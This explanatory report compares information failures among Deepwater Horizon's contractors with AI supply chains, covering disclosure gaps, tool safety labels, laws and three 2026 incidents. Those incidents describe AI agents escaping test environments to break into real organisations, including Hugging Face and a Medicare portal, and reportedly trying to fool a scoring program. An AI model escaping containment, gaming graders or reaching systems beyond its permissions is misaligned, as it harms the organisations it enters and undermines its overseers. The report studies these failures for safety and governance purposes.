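Public evidence that communication between companies has improved is hard to find. The SEMS rules require operators to give their audit reports to BSEE but not to publish them. An auditor could also confirm that an operator has signed an agreement with every contractor without finding out whether a driller knows what the cementers are worried about.

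The wording of the rules makes this problem more likely. Their stated goal is to promote safety by ensuring that personnel comply with the operator's policies and procedures. Supervisors must make sure that workers both understand and sign a job analysis, but a signature is much easier to check than understanding.

Transocean had plenty of paperwork before the blowout, but in the March 2010 survey some crews complained that its safety manual was "hard to navigate" and did not clearly separate what they had to do from how to do it. The researchers warned that front-line crews probably believed they knew all the hazards when they did not.

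The commission was also wary of the standards behind the paperwork. API, the industry's main lobbyist, writes many of them. The commission respected API's technical expertise, but one industry representative said that API's safety proposals had come to express the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could meet. The SEMS rules and the cement rules still rely on API documents.

The commission described SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight, as an alternative model. The Navy set it up after losing the USS Thresher and 129 people in 1963, and had not lost a certified submarine since. SUBSAFE also requires extensive documentation, but people must record why they did something as well as what they did. The Navy separates the managers responsible for cost and schedule from those who approve designs and those who enforce safety, and it treats audits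 as a chance to learn.

The Navy's submarine model would not transfer easily to offshore drilling, because an operator has less control over a dozen contractors than the Navy has over its submarines. But operators could adopt some of its practices. For example, before a negative pressure test, an auditor could ask the driller what each gauge should read, why, and whom to call if it reads something else.

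## Who holds which safety information when several companies build an AI product?

Most companies that sell an AI product rent the model from a developer, run it on another firm's computers and connect it to tools from other suppliers. As on the Deepwater Horizon, each company has first-hand knowledge of its own part and depends on the others for information about the rest. The documents they exchange cover models in some detail but finished products in much less. In three incidents in 2026, outside organisations either waited for a developer to tell them what its AI had done or noticed it before the developer did.

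### Five companies behind one refund assistant

Suppose a retailer wants an AI assistant that answers customers' questions and issues refunds. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system. A model developer trained the model and charges for access to it, and a cloud host supplies the computers. A payments company is the tool provider, because its software lets the assistant refund customers' cards. Before releasing the model, the developer hired an outside evaluator to test it for dangerous behaviour.

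Contracts differ, but a typical division of knowledge looks like this:

| Company | Sees first-hand | Usually learns from others |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data and methods, its own test results, faults that recur across customers | Customers' complaints, but seldom what each assistant may do or which tools it can call |
| Cloud host | Computing load, network traffic, outages, some access records | Little about what the product is for |
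| Deployer | Its instructions to the model, the permissions it grants, the harm a mistake would do | The developer's published tests, documentation and notices of changes; the tool provider's description of its tool |
| Tool provider | The tool's code and failures, the requests it receives | Each request, usually without the conversation behind it |
| Outside evaluator | The tests it built and how the model did in them | Whatever the developer discloses and agrees to have tested |

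If customers reach the model through the developer's own service, the developer may be able to inspect some of the traffic. But if the retailer downloads the model and runs it on its own machines, the developer sees only what the retailer reports.

Some faults do not belong to any one company. Suppose the payments tool reports a time-out although the refund went through. The model tries again because its training rewarded persistence, and the retailer has allowed refunds without human approval, so the customer gets the money twice. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes this kind of risk in general terms, as one that arises from the interaction of several companies' technologies and so may not appear until somebody uses the finished system.

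Companies can also unintentionally hide instructions from each other. A system prompt is standing text a company places before the user's messages to steer the model. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in the chain can add one, often without the others knowing. If the refund assistant starts treating some groups of customers worse, the retailer cannot tell whether the cause is its own prompt, an earlier company's prompt or the two together.

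Safety information is similarly split in HubSpot's Breeze, a product for building business agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, using tools with little supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that HubSpot provides templates, its business customers fill them in and decide which actions need approval, and OpenAI supplies the underlying models. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and its customers cannot inspect the underlying model's behavior. OpenAI has a fuller view of its own ChatGPT Agent because it controls the model and the software around it and can see how people use the product, though it has limited control over outside tools. Most agent makers cannot do the same because they depend on another company's model.

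In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues named this problem the "accountability horizon". As *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises it, a company can see little of the chain beyond the firms it has contracts with. The retailer has a contract with the model developer but probably none with the developer's evaluator, so it cannot ask the evaluator what went wrong in the tests. Also in 2023, Widder and Nafus found that guidelines for responsible AI often assume a central control that engineers in these chains do not have. For example, an engineer at the retailer may be told to check the training data for bias without having access to it.

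### The documents that pass along the chain

The best-known channel is the system card, a report on tests and known risks that a developer publishes with a new model or product. The retailer can read it before signing a contract. But a card for the model alone describes the model only with the tools and permissions the developer chose to test, and the retailer will give it different ones. Staufer and colleagues warn that such cards may give buyers and regulators false assurance, because an agent's most important safety behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and planning.

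Technical documentation covers the inputs the model accepts, its limits and its permitted uses. Change notices announce that the developer will update or withdraw a version, and can give the date and name the replacement. The developer does not know how the new version will handle this retailer's refunds, so the retailer has to run its own tests again, which it can do only if it kept them. Because so many products run on the same few models, Staufer and colleagues count a drop in one model's safety among the ways a single supplier could cause problems across the whole market.

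Information can also lose accuracy as companies pass it on. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins et al., 2025) studies a company that must explain each of its predictions but builds on models it cannot probe. Suppose a lender uses another firm's model to turn an applicant's documents into a score, then feeds the score into its own model. The lender can measure how much the score affected its decision, but it has to trust the other firm's explanation of what affected the score. If that explanation is approximate, its error carries over into the lender's explanation, and the problem grows with each additional company in the chain.

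#### Safety labels that tools give themselves

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents they examined supported it. Through MCP, a tool provider supplies the tool's name, a description and the inputs it expects. Since March 2025 it has also been able to attach annotations, which include four yes-or-no safety hints. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post lists the hints and their default values:

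| Hint | What "true" claims | What the AI application should assume if the hint is missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool only reads and changes nothing | It may change things |
| destructiveHint | It may delete or overwrite something | It may |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | A repeat may have a further effect |
| openWorldHint | It deals with outside systems, such as the web | It does |

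If the payments company provides no information about the refund tool, the application should assume by default that the tool can do damage and is unsafe to call twice, which is what it needs to know to avoid the double refund.

A false label is more dangerous than a missing one. If the payments company wrongly marks the tool as safe to repeat, the application may let the model send the refund again. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification therefore requires applications to treat such annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server (the program through which a provider offers its tools). The label itself can't establish that trust, so the retailer has to get it another way, for example by testing the tool or putting a warranty in the contract.

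The four hints also describe only a tool's intended behaviour. They do not cover how often the tool fails or recent incidents at other customers. A provider could include this information in the written description, but the hints do not prompt it to.

### How much do developers publish?

Staufer and colleagues looked for public evidence on 30 widely used agents, chosen from 95 candidates. They tried to fill 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in total, from documentation, websites, papers and correspondence with the developers. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies made substantive comments. The index describes the agents as of 31 December 2025.

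Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. For 135 of these 240 entries, the researchers found no public information.

| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|
| Business platforms | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat assistants with tools | 42 of 96 (44%) |

The index had 227 blank entries, for which researchers found no information. Safety entries made up about 18% of the index but roughly 60% of the blanks. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Only four products had a system card for the agent rather than the model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers reported capability test results for nine of the 30 agents.

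Business platforms have the most gaps and leave the most to their customers. Seven of the 13 platforms described safeguards that a customer could set up but did not describe an isolated environment to contain a misbehaving agent. The retailer in the example would then be responsible for designing the protections without knowing how the agent performed in tests.

These figures don't cover what companies tell each other privately. A large customer may receive test results under a confidentiality agreement, and a blank field in the index does not mean nobody ran the test. The index is a better guide to the information available to small deployers, who can seldom negotiate for private documents, and to people outside the supply chain.

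*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores the companies at the top of the chain, which develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the 2025 edition also added new indicators and companies, so the fall cannot be attributed entirely to the same firms disclosing less. Developers tend to publish the results of their tests for capabilities and risks, but give little detail on their methods, on outside involvement or on whether test questions had appeared in the training data, so a deployer may know a model's score without being able to judge how far to trust it.

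*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) reports a similar lack of documentation in AI supply chains, where companies often build on components with little record of what those components depend on or who else uses them. A developer that finds a dangerous fault may therefore not know everyone it should warn.

### Three incidents in 2026

All three incidents began in developers' own tests or internal work, before any customer was involved. They still show what a developer can know and how long it may take to recognise the significance of that information.

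| Incident | First unauthorised access | Developer traced it to its own models | Affected organisation heard from the developer | Noticed first by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | About 20 July | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | April | 24 July | From 27 July | Anthropic |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | OpenAI |

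#### Hugging Face published before OpenAI knew

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other companies. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI had the earliest warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents access the internet without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

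Hugging Face could see the break-in of 11 to 13 July but could not tell whose agents were responsible. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an OpenAI tool flagged unusual activity. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

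In *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, Satter, Seetharaman and Cai of Reuters wrote that OpenAI and Hugging Face first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July, after Hugging Face had called the FBI. This date and the earlier one of 17 July can both be right if the 17 July message dealt only with OpenAI's data as a customer. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

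The two companies' records also supported different explanations of the attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* recounts that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions and concluded that the agent was probably looking for the solutions to its test. OpenAI gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

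METR and Redwood's explanation is better supported, because Hugging Face had no access to the reasoning. But Forlini notes that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the decision to carry on after the June alert fell outside their work. OpenAI conceded in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

OpenAI's staff had the logs throughout. People familiar with the company's testing told Satter and colleagues that it often runs several evaluations at once, which produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

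#### A test environment with a way out

Irregular, an outside evaluator, tests AI models' hacking skills for several developers. In tests it ran with Anthropic, the company's Claude models had to break into simulated targets. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but the setup had left a route to the internet open, and the models attacked real organisations as if these were part of the exercise.

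*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the earliest incident was in April. Anthropic began looking for such incidents after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. It halted its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and found three incidents the next day, involving six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the organisations affected. By the end of the month it had reached two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to contact the third.

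Anthropic therefore had transcripts of the attacks for about three months without knowing what they contained. The fault was in the test environment, but nobody would check the environment unless they doubted the statement that it was closed. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, and said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sensible rule for a shared test environment, since either company could have checked the connection.

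On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had also got onto the internet during a test that Irregular ran and exploited a weakness in another company's service. Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) noted that Meta did not give the date of the test or name the service.

Irregular was then in the best position to know how far the problem had spread, because it worked for competing developers who could not see each other's tests. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had compromised real systems during the firm's tests. On 7 August, he asked whether other clients were affected. Irregular called the three known cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and said there were no open issues, but it would not give details while its investigation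 continued. Irregular may owe its clients confidentiality, but it could still have said whether it had warned all of them.

Anthropic kept searching, and by September it had scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the same outside partner had built all four. This suggests that the fault lay in one supplier's environments rather than across all of Anthropic's testing.

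In July, public disclosure did more to uncover incidents than any private channel between the companies. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to itself only after Hugging Face had disclosed it, and Anthropic reviewed its tests only after OpenAI had published its findings. Such a sequence can start only if the victim notices the attack, and the intruder at the Australian agency that runs Medicare left no obvious trace.

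#### Ninety-two days from a Medicare portal to the prime minister's office

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, tabled in parliament in November, to reconstruct what happened next.

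OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, 54 days later, while reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs in a search it began after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, another 29 days later, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it spent the time "validating and investigating the facts".

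The email went to the agency's address for security tips from the public. Nobody there saw it for almost 36 hours, and a weekend followed. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline. The country's AI Safety Institute and the offices of the prime minister and other ministers learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email and 92 days after the access.

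The information also changed as it was passed up to the minister. OpenAI's email disclosed that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or had deleted data. The briefing for the minister on 18 September went further, stating that there was no evidence of anyone accessing, altering or deleting "data" at all. Its writers may have meant personal data, but a minister could easily have concluded that the model had read nothing.

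By then officials were also worried about publicity. On 16 September OpenAI had announced a framework for publishing such incidents, and the minister's staff wanted to know whether it covered theirs. The agency's security chief said he would ask OpenAI to agree that nothing about the breach would be published unless both sides consented.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. But the agency had not detected the intrusion. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it might never have come to light without the company's email.

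Kwon also said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company had by then told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data.

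Kwon's lesson seems right for a case like this. An early warning with little detail would have let Services Australia close the portal in August. Warning early also means more false alarms, and the agency was already slow to respond to a true one sent to its public inbox. A named contact at each organization would have helped more than a longer investigation.

### Who must inform whom by law?

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct duty to pass information down the chain. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare documentation, and keep it up to date, for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must let those companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal duties.

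Annex XII sets the minimum contents. They include:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the policies on its use
- how it works with other hardware and software
- its general architecture and number of parameters
- the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the tools and instructions a company needs to integrate it
- where relevant, the type and origin of the training and testing data

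The annex does not list the results of safety tests. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to document their evaluation results, but that documentation is for regulators. To see a bad result, a company building on the model would have to argue that it is a "limitation" the company needs to understand. That is a reasonable reading of Article 53, but a developer could dispute it.

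Article 53 also preserves protections for intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, but does not set out how to weigh them against a customer's need to know. It gives a right to documentation only to companies that build the model into a system. If the retailer buys a finished assistant from a software firm, only the software firm has that right.

Article 25 covers tool providers only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The company that puts such a system on the market must have a written agreement with its tool and component suppliers specifying the information, technical access and other help they will give. The article also protects trade secrets and exempts most tools published under a free and open-source licence. An ordinary refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so the article would not require the payments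 company to give the retailer any information, access or help.

Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. Article 25 will apply later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

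American state laws mostly require developers to report to the state and the public. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model, and to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports to the state within 72 hours. California's definition of a critical incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it would probably not have covered the Medicare access. Neither law is designed mainly to warn deployers or the organisation whose systems an agent has entered.

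Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as passed, required developers of high-risk systems to give deployers documentation on known risks, and to tell them within 90 days of learning that a system had caused discrimination. Lawmakers postponed the law before it took effect.

Where no law sets a deadline, developers have set their own. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the document that worried the Australian officials, with six reports of unexpected behaviour by its models. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little more investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It set no fixed time for complex cases, which are the ones that may involve notifying somebody outside the company, so the people who need the information most urgently have no date by which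 to expect it.

OpenAI also decides which events count as security incidents. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring. Company officials knew but did not disclose it, and later said it was not a security incident. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages.

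In a suit filed on 16 November, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK notes that the higher figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome. The Australian government also plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027.

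## Which lessons from Macondo apply to AI, and where does the comparison fail?

Six lessons from Macondo seem to carry over to AI products, and most of them concern how companies report tests, changes and near misses. Few authors have compared Deepwater Horizon with AI directly. *Democratising AI* (2023) makes the clearest comparison, but it is about unchecked corporate power rather than what companies tell each other. It cites the spill as an avoidable disaster and warns that AI developers under fierce competition may also make rash decisions about releasing models.

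*The BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (Lewis, 2026) discusses the gap in knowledge between BP and its contractors, but applies the case to advanced nuclear energy. Large oil companies bought expertise from service companies such as Halliburton instead of developing it themselves, so they came to know less than their contractors about systems they were responsible for. A business that rents an AI model is in much the same position.

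Other writers have drawn on different accidents. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) takes seven lessons for AI from system safety, the study of how accidents arise from whole systems. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses cases such as Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle to argue that safe components do not guarantee a safe system. Some of this work supports the six lessons below, but those lessons are inferences from the Macondo record.

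### Report every test run, not only the best

Before the blowout, Halliburton gave BP one of its four foam test results. Afterwards, it defended the cement by citing the only result that was not a clear failure. An AI developer could be even more selective, because it can often repeat a safety test quickly and publish only the best run.

Suppose an unsafe system has a 25% chance of passing a test on any one run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails four times in a row is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 32%. It therefore passes at least once 68% of the time:

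1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68

A single reported pass is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe. Suppose also that a safe system passes 95% of runs, and that a customer initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

| What the customer learns | Chance if the system is safe | Chance if it is unsafe | Customer's new estimate that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the test once, and the system passed | 95% | 25% | 79% |
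| The system passed at least one of four runs | Almost 100% | 68% | 59% |
| It passed one run and failed three | 0.05% | 42% | 0.1% |
| It passed all four | 81% | 0.4% | 99.5% |

The second and third rows could describe the same four runs. A customer who hears only about the pass becomes slightly more confident, and may not know there were other runs. A customer who sees the full record should refuse the product.

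Real test runs are rarely fully independent. If they share the same flaw, they tend to produce the same result, and the unsafe system's chance of at least one pass falls towards 25%. If the developer adjusts the instructions or settings until the model does well, the chance can rise above 68%. Halliburton's laboratory also changed its test conditions when it doubled the stirring time before its last foam test.

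Publishing every test result could make the important ones hard to find, because developers run many exploratory tests and some tests don't work properly. Kroll and colleagues warn that a lot of irrelevant and incorrect documentation can be worse than none. A narrower rule would cover only the tests that a developer cites as evidence of safety. The developer could list each run of those tests on one line, with the model version, settings and result, and explain why it discarded any run. Halliburton said its 13 April test had used the wrong amount of cement blend. BP could have questioned that explanation if Halliburton had sent it with the result.

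### State the pass mark beside the result

BP had the results of one failed foam test but overlooked them, partly because Halliburton had listed the density without the target. A deployer can face the same problem when it reads a developer's test report. Suppose the developer reports that its model refused 97% of harmful requests. The deployer can't tell whether the developer considered this a pass, or whether it is good enough for a particular product. At that rate, if a product receives 1,000 harmful requests a day, the model will comply with about 30 of them.

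A precise pass mark can also measure the wrong thing. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that helped decide which patients in the United States should get extra care. Its developers used past healthcare costs to measure how ill people were. Black patients spent less than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though the developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. A pass mark for predicting costs would not have revealed the problem.

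Developers may also train a model to beat a published pass mark without making it safer. The mark is still worth publishing, but the developer should also state what the test measures and which uses it is meant to represent. The deployer needs a second pass mark for its own product, since only the deployer knows how much harm a mistake could do in that product.

### Agree before a test what result would stop the work

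The people discussing the 1,400 psi reading at Macondo were free to stop the job, but they had not agreed on a result that would require them to stop. Kroll and colleagues argue that permission to raise a concern is not enough unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat that concern as decisive.

Without such an agreement, people can respond to a bad result by changing the test instead of the plan. When a stress test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, the department changed core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that led to the bank's collapse.

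Large technology companies already use stop rules to keep their services running. In site reliability engineering, managers decide in advance how much downtime a service may have, and engineers can delay new features if downtime exceeds that limit. Managers can often override the rule, but they must then review what went wrong. Kroll and colleagues point out that this works because the company itself wants to avoid downtime. If a safety rule would reduce a company's sales and mostly protect outsiders, the company has less reason to keep it.

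AI developers' own policies illustrate the difficulty. In 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published policies for evaluating and reducing severe risks. But according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute found that the largest companies had since weakened key safety commitments. Anthropic got the best grade in the institute's index, a C+.

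A stop rule would be harder to abandon if the developer put it in its contracts with deployers, or if an outsider had to approve any change. The rule should also require staff who suspect a false alarm to find what is wrong with the test and repeat the test before they continue, because work at Macondo restarted with only a plausible explanation.

### Tell the other parties when a component changes

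BP decided to use six centralizers without telling Halliburton, whose computer model of the cement job depended on the number. AI suppliers can cause a similar problem by changing a model or tool that other companies have already tested.

Moving an unchanged component into a new product can be just as dangerous. Kroll and colleagues recount how Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker aircraft. The system had key differences in the MAX-8, which Boeing did not tell pilots about. Fatal accidents followed, and airlines could not fly the aircraft for well over a year. Similarly, when a deployer connects a well-tested model to a new payment tool, the combination is untested.

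Software companies make changes constantly, and deployers would soon ignore the notices if they received one for every change. A supplier can't know which small changes will disrupt which customer's product. It could limit its notices to changes in what a component does, what it can access and whether users can undo its actions. It could also let customers stay on the old version for a while. Deployers would still have to rerun their own tests after each notice.

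### Name who decides when the data conflict

During a pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon, one gauge read 1,400 psi and another read zero. BP's well site leader had the final say, so naming a decision-maker was not enough. He had no rule for conflicting readings and did not get an engineer's advice until after the group had accepted the test.

Responsibility in AI projects is often less clear than it was on the rig. *What's my role?* (2024) recommends mapping who is responsible for what in safety-critical AI systems, so companies can find duties that conflict, overlap or belong to nobody. Suppose a developer's monitoring shows a model working normally while a deployer's customers report strange refunds. Without a prior agreement about who investigates, each company can wait for the other to do it.

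However, the named person may simply take the blame. After an Uber automated car killed a cyclist in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the car's system had also failed to recognise the cyclist. Kroll and colleagues use the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they could not fully control. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) similarly notes that the most visible cause of a mishap is often not where people made the decisions.

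The decision-maker therefore needs the data, the authority to stop the system and a default rule for unclear results. Transocean's own expert said at trial that an inconclusive pressure test counts as a failure. An AI deployer could likewise treat conflicting test results as a failure and suspend an agent's riskiest permissions until somebody has explained them.

### Pass near misses to those who face the same hazard

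As far as anyone knows, Transocean's warning about its North Sea near miss never reached the Deepwater Horizon. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds a similar problem in AI, where companies learn about failures and attacks in isolation and share the lessons inconsistently, if at all. It ranks improving the sharing of incidents and near misses second among its priorities for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. One proposal is an information sharing and analysis centre, a body through which companies in the same industry exchange warnings.

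AI companies committed in 2023 to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, 90% for its plans to share information with other companies and governments. The score reflects what G42 wrote in its framework, not whether a useful warning has reached anybody. Similarly, Transocean posted its advisory where every rig could find it, which did not ensure that crews read it.

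Companies have good reasons to keep near misses quiet, since a report may help competitors or people who want to sue. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, suggests a reason to cooperate anyway. He describes the largest AI companies as hostages of one another, because one reckless company can push the rest to follow, and points to the nuclear industry as a model of self-regulation. But oil companies also had a common interest in avoiding disasters, and neither Shell nor Transocean published the details of the North Sea incident.

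Protecting people who report hazards may work better than appealing to common interest. Kroll and colleagues cite protected reporting schemes in aviation and medicine, which aim to make it safe for individuals to reveal hazards. Warnings also need to reach everyone with the same hazard, whatever product they make. For example, if an email assistant and a coding agent use the same file tool, a fault in that tool matters to both deployers.

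### An office agent archives the wrong files

Imagine an accountancy firm with an office agent built from one company's model and another company's storage tool. A manager asks it to move old drafts out of the shared folders, and the following happens:

1. The agent picks out files with "draft" in their names. These include 300 signed tax returns, because staff often forget to rename a document after a client signs it.
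2. The agent uses the storage tool's "archive" command. The model's developer trained it to ask for permission before deleting files, but not before archiving them.
3. A month earlier, the storage company had changed the command so that it erased archived files after 30 days.
4. Nobody needs the tax returns for a month, and then they are gone.

Each company knew something that could have prevented the loss:

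| Company | What it knew | What the firm could have done if it had known |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | In tests, the model sorted files by name without opening them | Checked the list before the agent moved anything |
| Storage company | "Archive" now leads to permanent deletion | Blocked the command or kept its own copies |

Either fact would have been enough if the firm had acted on it. Each can be stated in a sentence without revealing how the supplier built its product. An overall score would have been less useful, because a model could follow 99% of office instructions correctly and still make this mistake.

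Neither supplier could have known about the firm's habit of leaving "draft" in file names. The firm was therefore best placed to put the facts together, as BP was at Macondo, but it needed to get two of those facts from the suppliers.

The firm could also have protected itself without their help by keeping the tax returns in a separate backup that the agent could not alter. The backup would serve the same purpose as the second barrier that regulators now require in a well.

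### Where the comparison fails

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes three views among experts on how closely AI companies should copy other high-risk industries. Some think AI companies can adopt existing controls with only minor changes. Others have found that methods from aviation and medical devices reveal hazards in AI but work only with continuous monitoring after release. A third group would choose different tools for different kinds of harm, and the paper's own cases fit this view best. The differences between a well and an AI product also favour this selective approach.

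#### A model may have thousands of deployers

Macondo had one operator, but a model developer may have thousands of customers. The developer can send them all the same test results, pass marks and change notices, so those lessons still apply. Near-miss reports may be even more valuable in AI, because one fault can affect many products.

Naming one person to settle conflicts is harder in AI, since no company oversees every product built on a model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Under that division, each deployer can name its own decision-maker, and each supplier can provide a contact who answers urgent questions. Small deployers will have trouble getting more than a contact from suppliers, because they lack BP's bargaining power.

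#### Models change after release

A developer can update an AI model many times, whereas cement sets once. A list of test results therefore needs a version number and a date, and customers should not assume that it applies to the next version. Repeated updates also make change notices more important. Stop rules need to cover problems that appear after release as well as tests before it.

#### Disclosure can help attackers

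Nobody could have used the density of Halliburton's foam to sabotage the well, but if a developer publishes the exact wording that gets round a model's safeguards, other people can use it straight away. Cybersecurity companies deal with this risk through coordinated disclosure, which means privately telling whoever can fix a weakness and publishing the details later.

AI companies can apply the same method to near misses and failed tests. The developer can tell deployers that a safeguard failed, how often, and which permissions to restrict, without supplying the wording that got past it. But this works only if somebody can fix the weakness. If the developer doesn't know how, it must choose between leaving deployers uninformed and risking a leak.

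#### Trade secrets and competition law limit sharing

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* attributes silos in AI supply chains mainly to commercial confidentiality. But a developer can usually report a failed test without revealing how it trained the model. Kroll and colleagues cite a proposal by Keller and Aplin to let democratic governments shape the scope of intellectual property law, which would allow targeted disclosures about how AI systems behave.

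Competition law mostly affects exchanges between rivals. An agreement among developers to delay their products could look like an attempt to restrict supply, so a shared stop rule may need approval from a regulator. A warning about a faulty test environment is much less likely to cause legal trouble, especially if it leaves out prices and release plans. A developer that reports a fault to its own customers runs even less legal risk.

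#### AI has fewer agreed measures of failure

Everyone on a rig understands the units on a pressure gauge, but there is no similar unit for how safe a model is. A blowout is also a single, visible event, whereas an AI system could treat some job applicants unfairly for years without anyone noticing the failure.

The contrast is smaller for cement, because the industry's guidance on foam stability did not give numerical limits either. Deployers can also measure some AI failures quite easily. The accountancy firm could count the files its agent archived without permission and set the pass mark at zero. Pass marks and stop rules are therefore much more useful for specific actions than for broad claims that a model is "safe" or "aligned".

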